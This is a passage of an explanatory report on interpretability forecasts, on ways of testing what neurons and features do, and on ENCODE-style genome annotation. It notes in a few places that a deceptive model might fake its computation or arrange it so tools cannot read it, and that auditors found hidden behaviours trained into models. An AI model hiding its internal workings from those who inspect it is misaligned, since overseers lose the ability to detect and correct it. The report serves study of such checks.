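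If "by 2027" means before the year begins, Anthropic has missed the target, with less than a month left. If it means by the end of 2027, the company has a year to replace tests whose sensitivity its reviewers doubt with tests they would call reliable, and its models will be more capable by then. Amodei foresaw this difficulty when he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and warned that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, although Amodei had called for a slowdown.

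### "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out"

Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, made a far more ambitious forecast than Amodei. In the 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, a host asked whether researchers would ever confidently understand the features, circuits, patterns and weights of a neural network, and if so, in which year. Ho said 2028 and told the hosts to hold him to it.

Taken literally, "all" covers every level of understanding, including the ability to rule behaviours out. Ho also warned that the answer might not take the form of features and circuits, and that the field might have to rethink a network's basic units of computation. This warning makes the forecast more thoughtful but harder to score, because features and circuits are what anyone would count.

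Ho suggested measuring progress by how much of a network researchers can reconstruct from the concepts they extract. This is useful because it gives them a number to track over time. But even a perfect reconstruction would prove only that the extracted concepts can replace the original activations, not that anyone knew what the concepts meant or how the network used them.

Ho was more cautious in writing. In his Goodfire essay *On Optimism for Interpretability*, he calls the timeline uncertain and says that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained. He guesses that fewer than 150 people in the world work on interpretability full time, and takes this as a sign that the field has barely tried yet. That is a fair reason to expect faster progress once more people join, but less of a reason to expect so small a field to understand neural networks in three years.

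In the interview, Ho admitted that Goodfire had not yet worked out how to make precise edits to a model without side effects. His colleague Nick Cammarata has more recently claimed that most neurons are already interpretable. If that held up, it would make the 2028 forecast more plausible, but even a complete set of interpretable neurons would not explain how they work together. Ho's essay is probably a better guide to his beliefs than the interview. Taken literally, the 2028 forecast will almost certainly prove wrong.

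### What 2,778 AI researchers thought

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Only about 20% of those who answered gave this better than even odds.

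This standard is closer to explaining one decision at a time than to understanding a whole network. A model could meet it by accurately describing its own reasoning, even if nobody had reverse-engineered the model. But someone would have to compare those descriptions with the model's mechanism to verify them, so scoring the forecast would still require interpretability.

An advantage of the survey is that most respondents had no stake in interpretability. But probably few of them had followed it closely, and they answered before researchers had extracted millions of features from a commercial model or traced circuits in one. Nothing published by December 2026 clearly shows that the optimistic fifth of respondents were right.

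### Why some researchers expect less

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, used to think that looking inside a model was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. By May 2025 he had changed his mind. He is still optimistic that interpretability can show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

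Nanda accepts that a deceptive model may have more trouble faking its computation than telling its developers what they want to hear. But he objects that people who point out the flaws in ordinary testing overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Sparse autoencoders miss things and reconstruct activations imperfectly. Networks also seem to combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases and partly learned behaviors. Nanda guesses that important abilities such as deception belong to the clean part, but he is not sure.

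The hardest problem is proving that a network lacks something, such as a circuit for deception. Nobody knows whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the network to be sure, and they have no independent record of what happens inside it to check their answer against. A sufficiently capable model might even learn to arrange its computation so that existing tools could not read it.

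Nanda's forecast has no date and concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He doubts that current research, in interpretability or anything else, will produce highly reliable safeguards for it, where "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei could therefore meet his goal of detecting most problems without contradicting Nanda. They disagree more directly about the later "MRI", which Amodei expects to work on very advanced AI. Nanda would still use interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of defence, for example by first running internal checks that need little computation, then slower ones when something looks wrong.

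He is also less certain than his conclusion sounds. He calls forecasting future research a highly questionable exercise, and says he cannot reason well about what would happen if large numbers of AI systems as capable as people worked on the problem. That limitation matters more now than in 2025, because AI does a growing share of AI research.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticize the whole mechanistic approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that years of work have produced little practical insight, as one should expect with a complex system. A large model can take up a terabyte of storage, and there may be no accurate summary of it short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend starting with broad patterns of activation that correspond to something like honesty, much as meteorologists study storms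 without following every molecule. Hendrycks helped develop this alternative, so he is not a neutral judge.

The argument about length is a strong objection to Ho's forecast, which requires people to understand everything. It is a much weaker objection to Amodei's, because a diagnostic tool only has to find specific faults. The BCL11A therapy somewhat supports this distinction, because regulators approved it before anyone could explain why it worked so well.

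In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, a much simpler method that takes a weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chooses concrete safety problems and judges a method by whether it helps with a task that has a measurable result.

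The team's decision is some of the better evidence against the early dates, because the team knows the methods well, had put years into them, and had little to gain from lowering expectations. But the decision was about where its researchers could be most useful, and it doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

### The case for trying to understand everything

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, answered that case in the same month with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that a real understanding of a mechanism should carry over to new situations, whereas a method tuned to known problems may fail on kinds of problem its developers have not imagined. Gao also disputes the claim that the ambitious programme lacks a measure of progress. Researchers can look for the smallest circuit that still performs a task when they ablate the rest of the network, and track whether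 such circuits are getting simpler.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. However, such models take far more computing power to train and run, and the tasks were as simple as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. The result is a good reason to keep funding the programme, but it is little help in forecasting when people will understand neural networks.

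Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center, has given a more recent estimate. His organisation looks for algorithms that would predict a network's behaviour from its weights, without a person having to follow the explanation. In November 2026 he put the chance of success "in a game-changing way" at 5% or 10%, according to Henry, but still thought it was probably the most promising approach for the effort it takes. Success would come close to the most demanding level, because an algorithm might be able to estimate how often a model would do something too rare for tests to catch. Christiano's estimate is the only one here in which a method's supporter gives it low odds.

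### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Made | Due | Level of understanding | What would meet it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability can "reliably detect most model problems" (Anthropic's goal, Amodei) | 2025 | 2027 | More than labels, less than ruling out | A tool that reliably finds over half of the problems in current models | Not met, likely to miss |
| "MRI for AI" (Amodei) | 2025 | 2030–2035 | The same, for very advanced AI | A routine scan that finds many kinds of problem | Not yet due |
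| "Figure it all out" (Ho) | 2025 | 2028 | All levels | Predicting and ruling out behaviour in a whole modern network | Not yet due, almost certain to miss |
| Users can know the true reasons for a system's choices (AI Impacts) | 2023 | 2028 | Explaining single decisions | Explanations that match the mechanism | Not yet due, most thought it unlikely |
| No highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence from current methods (Nanda) | 2025 | – | Ruling out | Superintelligence arrives and the safeguards fall short | Cannot be scored yet |
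| 5–10% chance that analysing weights succeeds (Christiano) | 2026 | – | Predicting and ruling out | An algorithm that works out a model's behaviour from its weights | Cannot be scored yet |

These forecasts are vaguer than the best genomic ones, which people could check by counting sequenced letters or looking up the price of a genome. Amodei's "most" and Ho's "all" are more like Collins's prediction that scientists would understand the genetic basis of most diseases, which sounded precise but didn't define what understanding a disease meant. Collins later judged his own list of six forecasts and concluded that all of them had been met. Anthropic may similarly end up judging its own forecast at the end of 2027, because it chooses many of the tests and controls much of the evidence.

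Like Collins, the optimists have work to promote. Amodei used his forecast to argue that companies should spend more on interpretability, and that the United States should restrict chip exports to gain a year or two to finish the work. He also expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage. Ho, whose forecast is 2028, runs a company that sells interpretability technology and has to raise money for it.

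Amodei's and Ho's forecasts are also not independent. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, which Ho thought was the first company it had invested in, and Ho's essay adopts Amodei's description of a race. Their two optimistic dates should therefore count for less than two independent forecasts.

The biggest problem for these forecasts may be that their target keeps changing. Amodei and Ho made forecasts about whatever models exist when the date arrives, and AI developers replace their models every few months. Amodei noted that Anthropic's larger models were more complicated than the one in which it had found 30 million features. Biologists, by contrast, have been studying essentially the same human genome since 2003, so what they learned about a gene in 2005 still counts toward understanding it. A forecast about a specific model from 2025 would resemble the genomic forecasts, and researchers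 might well fulfil it.

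## What counts as knowing what a neuron or feature does?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in a modern language model have one main function. That estimate and Jacob Hilton's figure of less than 0.01% could both be right, because the two researchers counted different things and had different standards for understanding them.

Researchers check what a neuron or feature does in roughly three ways. They see whether a description fits the inputs that activate it, remove or amplify it and measure the effect, or trace what later parts of the network do with its output. A neuron can pass one of these tests and fail another, much as a stretch of DNA can bind a protein without doing anything for the cell.

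### Inputs, effects and uses

Testing a description against inputs is common and takes little compute. Researchers collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, ask a language model to describe what they have in common, and score the description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three scoring methods. In detection, another model reads the description and picks out the passages that activate the neuron. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some words marked and judges whether those words are the ones that activate the neuron. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the neuron will activate at each word, and researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. Simulation takes more compute than the other two methods.

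Removing a neuron tests whether anything depends on it, but other neurons can compensate for the loss. Shone and Dunlap found that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone who removed them one at a time could easily conclude that none of them mattered.

Amplifying a neuron has the opposite problem, because it can produce effects that the neuron never has in normal use. The website *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in the language model Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. But the pushes started at 1.25 times the typical size of the entire signal they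 were added to, so that answer is weak evidence about what the neuron normally does.

Researchers trace a neuron's use by following its output forward. When a neuron in a language model fires, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to translate these patterns into words, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The Llama neuron that promotes the name "John" looks inconsistent if researchers judge it by its inputs, but consistent if they judge it by its output.

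These results depend on the lens, which Anthropic is still improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that the original lens relies on an average that noisy measurements corrupt, and that a corrected lens more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The lens also shows only what a neuron tends to do to the final text. It doesn't show which later neurons use the neuron's output, which is the stricter test Cammarata applied when he withdrew the car-and-dog example.

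### How well do the genomic meanings of function fit?

A description of a neuron's inputs is closest to biochemical activity, since both show when something happens but not whether it matters. ENCODE's criterion would be useless for a neural network, though, because it accepted any reproducible signature. A network run twice on the same text gives essentially the same activations, so every neuron that ever fires would count as functional. Requiring a description to predict when a neuron fires is a more demanding test.

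Removal and tracing are both ways to look for causal roles. Removal measures how much a part contributes to some capacity of the network, and tracing shows how it contributes. Researchers have to choose the capacity first, as they do with DNA, because a neuron may be irrelevant to writing French and essential to writing computer code.

Selected-effect function has a partial counterpart in training. Training adjusts weights to reduce prediction error, so a neuron's past usefulness helps explain its current weights. It does not explain why the neuron exists, because developers fix the number of neurons before training starts. The evidence is also much better than in biology, because developers can save copies of a network during training and see how a neuron changes, while geneticists have to infer past selection by comparing species.

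The biggest difference is in what people want to know. Many of ENCODE's critics preferred the selected-effect definition because it separates DNA that helps an organism survive from DNA that merely does something. Safety researchers worry about what a model will do in situations its training never covered. If a neuron helps a model break into a company's computers, that matters even if training never rewarded that use. Causal roles are therefore the more useful kind of function for safety, even though a part can have many and researchers can never be sure they have listed them all.

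### The case against superposition

Researchers have observed neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Superposition is one explanation for them, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Cammarata disputes this explanation, at least for InceptionV1.

When researchers first studied InceptionV1's last layer, they could interpret almost none of its neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, this was because the layer had too few neurons to give each feature its own. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had been the cause, the improvements should not have helped so much. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller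 versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for all cars, instead of combining unrelated concepts.

Africa (2026), summarizing the essay in *David Africa's Shortform*, also reports that when Cammarata forced layers down to very few neurons, they seemed to stay interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which the set of things a neuron detects expands step by step during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think that it detected unrelated things. Cammarata now also thinks that the famous neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape they have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes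 an article in MIT Technology Review.

A neuron that fires for both cats and cars may well be responding to a V shape, but explanations like this are easy to find afterwards because almost any two things have something in common. This one needs a further test, such as whether the neuron also fires for V shapes that are neither cats nor cars. Without such tests, a researcher who is good at spotting patterns will conclude that few neurons respond to unrelated things.

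Another old image network, AlexNet, provides some contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations of AlexNet based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the combinations of neurons that account for most of the variation in activity. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet has the same kind of architectural faults as InceptionV1. That would defend his account of modern networks, but it would also make it harder to use evidence from old networks against him.

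### Nine-tenths of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B

The essay's best-known figure comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in recent models can take positive or negative values, and a neuron may do different things depending on the sign, so Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a pole. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

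Cammarata acknowledges how much these numbers depend on definitions. The share of neurons with one job depends on the cutoff below which the audit ignores activations. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* fires strongly for the ship and weakly for voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. The share also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether the same idiom in two languages is one or two. He did not think a single score mattered much, but kept one because early reviewers of the essay felt lost without it.

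In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The 90% figure came three years later from a project that used different models, tools and definitions of success, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of progress.

### What Goodfire tested

The companion paper, by Tigges and colleagues, has more measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each word fragment, or token, to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They looked for evidence that neurons are hopeless as units of study because they have no identifiable role by themselves, fire on too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or can't be described precisely enough to predict their activity. They concluded that none of these was generally true.

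In one ablation, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 expert neurons available for each token and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that strong activations account for most of what these neurons contribute to the model's predictions, and it justifies concentrating on them.

They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped its activations by role, calling each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This part of the paper deals most directly with use, because it can treat dissimilar passages as one job if the network does the same thing with them. A neuron can still have a rare second mode. One neuron for Colorado also has a mode for tornadoes, yet the description "Colorado" alone would be right nearly every time.

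Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado is easier to tell from a random passage than from one about Utah. The figure also makes the predictions sound more reliable than they are for a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the model is wrong about 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Among 10,000 passages, the model would correctly pick 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also pick 495 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 16% of its picks would be right.

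A harder test is whether a description can stand in for the neuron. Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that perfect guesses would have repaired. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and perfect guesses lowered it by 0.008, a 73% recovery would lower it by 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage.

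The agents also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This may be the most persuasive result, because it tested the descriptions on text that hadn't been used to write them. It shows that a description can identify something that activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out that other things activate it too. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

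### A smaller share but more neurons

Their figures for removing weak activations come from one model. In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the experiment on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within that limit.

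Larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest also has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened, less dramatically, in the other families of ordinary, or dense, models, which use all their neurons on every token:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
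|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For anyone who wants to explain a model's output, the number of neurons involved matters more than the share. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, explaining one token might still require mentioning 286,000 neurons. The true minimum is probably lower, because the strongest neurons are not always the most useful, and a better way of choosing them might need fewer. inneratom-ai credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and accurate.

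The study also found that Goodfire's model was less sparse when all its active neurons were counted. The 7.8% figure covers only the experts that the router chooses. The model also has a shared expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, while a rule that ranks all the neurons together needs to keep 12% to stay within the same loss limit.

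Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because the router sorts the tokens before they reach each expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the text beforehand. The study had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on which token is being routed.

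Another doubt is whether an explanation still holds on different kinds of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts unfamiliar cases, and suggests trying Goodfire's methods on gibberish, on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to break its safeguards. A description of a neuron should also tell researchers more about the model's behaviour than they would learn from reading the prompt. These demands are sensible because safety researchers most need explanations where a model behaves strangely.

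Well-known researchers are divided over the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts thought it did not make the underlying problems any easier, and Neel Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata has acknowledged that some readers took his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

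Practical tests give the neuron approach moderate support. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training a new tool. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models.

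### How bad is a 2.9% rise in loss?

Tigges and colleagues call the effect of a 2.9% rise in loss modest. Small changes in loss can mean large changes in quality, however, and this has caused trouble for sparse autoencoders too. A common measure of how well an autoencoder stands in for the original activations is

loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with stand-in) ÷ (loss with zeros − original loss)

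Researchers measure the model's loss when it runs normally, when one layer's activations are replaced by zeros, and when they are replaced by the autoencoder's approximation. In an invented example, these losses are 2.0, 12.0 and 2.2. Zeros raise the loss by 10, and the approximation avoids 9.8 of that increase, so it scores 98%. The score is this high mainly because the model barely works with a layer of zeros, so almost any other replacement does much better.

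Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed a more revealing comparison, based on how much compute it would take to train a model with the same loss as the one containing the autoencoder. By that standard, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model as poor as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying circuits requires inserting several autoencoders at once, which may degrade the model further.

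If each doubling of training compute lowered the loss by 3%, for example, the rise from 2.0 to 2.2 would be like losing almost nine-tenths of the compute, despite the score of 98%. Goodfire's 2.9% rise would be like losing about half of it. That is modest enough for finding out which neurons contribute most, but it is a lot to leave out of a complete explanation.

Leo Gao largely agreed with Bushnaq and said that comparing with zeros gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda agreed too, but warned that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into compute. He added that researchers did not know how to evaluate autoencoders.

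Bushnaq raised a further problem that no conversion can fix. An autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or a tenth, and still raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit. A feature that matters in one conversation in a million barely affects average loss, but a rare, dangerous behaviour could depend on it.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Heap and colleagues ran a null control for the input test by replacing the trained weights of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the original and randomized models, picked 100 random features from each autoencoder, and had a Llama model write descriptions of the features and score them, mostly by fuzzing.

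In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. The scoring method did not pass everything, though. In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave each word a new random set of numbers every time it appeared, so that the network could not recognize it, and scores fell to about chance.

Features of a random network can have accurate labels because the network still passes on information about its input. If it always receives the word "Tuesday" as the same numbers, its random layers will transform them fairly consistently, and an autoencoder can find a feature that fires on "Tuesday". The label is correct, but it describes the text more than anything the network has learned.

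The features in random and trained networks differed in ways the scores did not reflect. In random networks, features tended to fire on one word or a few in every layer. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest Pythia models, and an earlier study had found the same in single-layer networks, so the problem seems to grow with model size.

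Feature labels need a random baseline, much as a reproducible effect of DNA in mouse retinas meant little until researchers knew what random sequences did. If 85 of 100 features in a trained network got good labels, but so did 80 of 100 in its randomized copy, the 85 would be poor evidence of how much researchers understood about what the network had learned.

This control mainly casts doubt on descriptions of inputs. A random network's predictions are already useless, so removing a part can hardly make them worse, and Heap and colleagues note that loss recovered is meaningless for such a network. Goodfire's 73% therefore seems safer from this objection than its 95%. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions in a trained network, which is a different control from using an untrained network.

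*Methodological disaster zone*, a text on Stanford University's website, cites the finding that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts. An autoencoder can therefore be not worth its complexity even when its labels are accurate. Deep models of gene perturbation have had much the same problem when compared with simple sums.

### How 90%, 3% and 0.01% can all be right

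Cammarata's 90%, Hilton's 0.01% and the 3% implied by Amodei's essay differ in what they count:

| Figure | Counted as known | Out of | What it takes to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% (Cammarata) | Neuron poles with one main job | All neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | A short description fits the main activations |
| About 3% (from Amodei) | 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet | Perhaps a billion concepts, even in a small model | An autoencoder has extracted the feature |
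| Less than 0.01% (Hilton) | Workings that researchers understand | All the workings of a top model | Presumably an explanation of the mechanism |

All three could describe a single model. Suppose a hypothetical model has a million neurons, and so two million poles. Researchers have found one main function for 1.8 million of the poles, or 90%. The model also stores a billion finer concepts in combinations of neurons, and an autoencoder has extracted 30 million of them, or 3%. Each neuron significantly affects 1,000 later ones, which makes a billion connections. Researchers have traced and tested 50 circuits with 1,000 connections each. Those 50,000 connections are 0.005% of the billion, well below Hilton's limit.

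Correct labels for most neurons need not bring researchers close to understanding the network, because an explanation may need many labelled neurons at once. Suppose 90% of neurons have correct labels and the gaps fall at random. The chance that a circuit of ten neurons is fully labelled is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. For a circuit of 100 neurons, it is about 0.003%. The 90% figure and the circuit sizes are invented, and Hilton may have had another calculation in mind. Real gaps may fall mostly on unimportant neurons, which would do less harm than random gaps, or on the hardest and most interesting ones, which would do more.

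The 3% figure is the least reliable of the three, because its denominator is a guess and its numerator comes from a different model. Researchers can also extract a feature without knowing what it does. Cammarata's argument affects this figure most. If networks do not store large numbers of extra concepts in combinations of neurons, there may not be a billion features to find, and the share already known could be much higher. Hilton's figure would barely change, since researchers would still have to work out how the neurons act together. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next by having neurons labelled independently.

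## What did large annotation projects achieve, and would they work for neural networks?

Large annotation projects gave biologists standard lists of genes and regulatory elements, with data that anyone could reuse, but they explained few of the parts they listed. For neural networks, a program can now label a feature for a few cents. Many of these labels also describe what activates the feature in other models, but they are much less reliable about what the feature does there.

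### ENCODE from 2003 to 2026

When ENCODE began in 2003, geneticists knew that natural selection protected about 5% of the genome, but according to *Perspectives on ENCODE*, they had identified specific regulatory elements in only a few well-studied places. NHGRI funded a pilot that compared methods on 1% of the genome, and then three larger phases.

| Phase | Main results | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
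| Pilot | 2007 | Detailed maps of 1% of the genome |
| Phase 2 | 2012 | 1,640 datasets covering the whole genome |
| Phase 3 | 2020 | 5,992 new datasets and a registry of 926,535 human and 339,815 mouse elements |
| Phase 4 | 2026 | A larger registry, with 2.37 million human and 967,000 mouse elements |

By 2012 NHGRI had spent about $288 million: $40 million on the pilot, $123 million on the second phase, and $125 million on new technology and on parallel work in laboratory animals.

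ENCODE's second phase is famous for the disputed claim that 80% of the genome is functional, but the registry that followed has probably been more useful. ENCODE separates ground-level annotations, which come directly from one kind of experiment, from integrative ones, such as the registry, which combine several. To make a registry entry, ENCODE starts with a site where the chromatin is open and merges overlapping sites from different experiments. It keeps the result only if histone tags or the binding of CTCF, a protein that helps to fold DNA, provide further support, so RNA alone is no longer enough for an entry.

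The registry's entries are still only candidates. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* reported that the 2020 elements covered 7.9% of the human genome, which works out at about 260 letters each. If the newer elements are of similar length, 2.37 million of them cover about a fifth of the genome. Rands and colleagues found 8.2% of the genome to be under constraint, so more than half of the DNA in the registry would show no sign that selection protects it.

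UMass Chan Medical School's *Zhiping Weng and Jill Moore build registry* (2026) says that the update "nearly tripled" the number of known potential elements. The actual factor is about 2.6, and *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) credits the increase to both new datasets and better computational methods. The number of entries therefore reflects how hard researchers have looked and what software they used, as well as how much they have learned.

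### Catalogues of what genes do

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary of about 40,000 terms for describing what a gene's product does chemically, which larger process it takes part in, and where in the cell it works. Researchers who ran the databases for fruit flies, mice and yeast started it in 1998 because each group described the same functions in different words. The 2025 compendium uses this vocabulary to list a function for about 82% of human protein-coding genes.

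Other projects run experiments on the genes themselves. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, founded in 2011, puts every line of its knockout mice through the same tests of the heart, blood, bones, hearing and behaviour. Of the first 1,751 genes it studied, 410 were essential, meaning that mice without them died before weaning. A standard set of tests can find effects that nobody was looking for, which partly corrects the habit of studying familiar genes, although it misses any effect the tests don't measure.

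NHGRI's newer programmes rely more on perturbation to seek the causal evidence that a catalogue of biochemical activity lacks. Impact of Genomic Variation on Function (IGVF), which NHGRI announced in 2021 with $185 million over five years, changes DNA variants and regulatory elements, measures the effects, and uses the results to train and test predictive models. MorPhiC, announced in 2022 with $42.5 million over five years, disables genes in human cells instead of mice, starting with 1,000 genes.

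### One annotation, from the experiment to the copies

The 2008 experiment in which lowering BCL11A raised fetal haemoglobin can illustrate how a result becomes an annotation. A curator, a biologist whose job is to turn papers into database records, reads the paper and chooses a term such as "negative regulation of transcription". The record names the gene, the term, the paper, and an evidence code for the kind of support behind the claim. These are some of the common codes:

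| Code | Meaning | What supports the annotation |
|---|---|---|
| IDA | Inferred from direct assay | An experiment measured the function itself |
| IMP | Inferred from mutant phenotype | Researchers changed the gene and saw an effect |
| ISS | Inferred from sequence or structural similarity | A curator judged that a similar gene does the same thing |
| IBA | Inferred from biological aspect of ancestor | Curators traced the function through the gene's family tree |
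| IEA | Inferred from electronic annotation | Software assigned the term, and no curator checked that case |

The BCL11A experiment would count as IMP. Curators or software can then copy the annotation to the mouse version of the gene, and then to related genes in rats, cows and other species, which nobody has tested. Most genes in most species get their annotations this way. The copying is reasonable because genes that descend from a common ancestor often keep its function.

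Copying a label from one gene to another goes wrong most easily when the label is too specific. "Suppresses transcription" would be true of the mouse gene, but "switches off fetal haemoglobin" would be false, because ordinary mice have no separate fetal form. If a program copied the second label to the mouse gene and other programs copied it from there, a hundred species might soon have matching records. A biologist who saw them could mistake the agreement for confirmation, although every record would be based on the same experiment on human cells.

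Errors of this kind are common. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes et al., 2009) checked 37 well-studied enzyme families in four databases. Swiss-Prot, where curators review the entries, had almost no errors for most families. In the other three, average error rates ranged from 5% to 63% across the larger groups the families belonged to, and most errors assigned a more specific function than the evidence supported.

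The Gene Ontology limits the spread of errors by requiring curators who copy a function from a similar gene to record which gene they used, and to use one with experimental evidence. If somebody later withdraws the original claim, curators can find its copies. They cannot do this in a database that stores only the final label, and biologists who download a list of functions without the evidence codes cannot tell which functions were copied.

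### Were the consortia worth the money?

Their best product was probably standardized data. ENCODE processes each type of experiment with the same software, so a researcher can compare liver with brain without first checking whether two laboratories defined a signal differently. The phase 3 datasets came from 4,834 experiments on human samples and 1,158 on mouse samples, according to GEN, and are all free to download. The University of California, Santa Cruz added the 2026 registry to its widely used genome browser within about a week of the registry's publication. Nassar (2026), in *New ENCODE cCREs track available for human (hg38)*, gives a slightly lower count of 2,348,854 elements and notes that the browser archives the older version, which lets researchers check work that depended on it.

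The most valuable reuse of ENCODE's data so far has been training AlphaGenome, a use the project's founders could hardly have planned for. The model learned to predict gene regulation largely from measurements by ENCODE and similar projects, some more than a decade old. Thousands of small laboratories, each with its own methods, would have had trouble producing such a training set.

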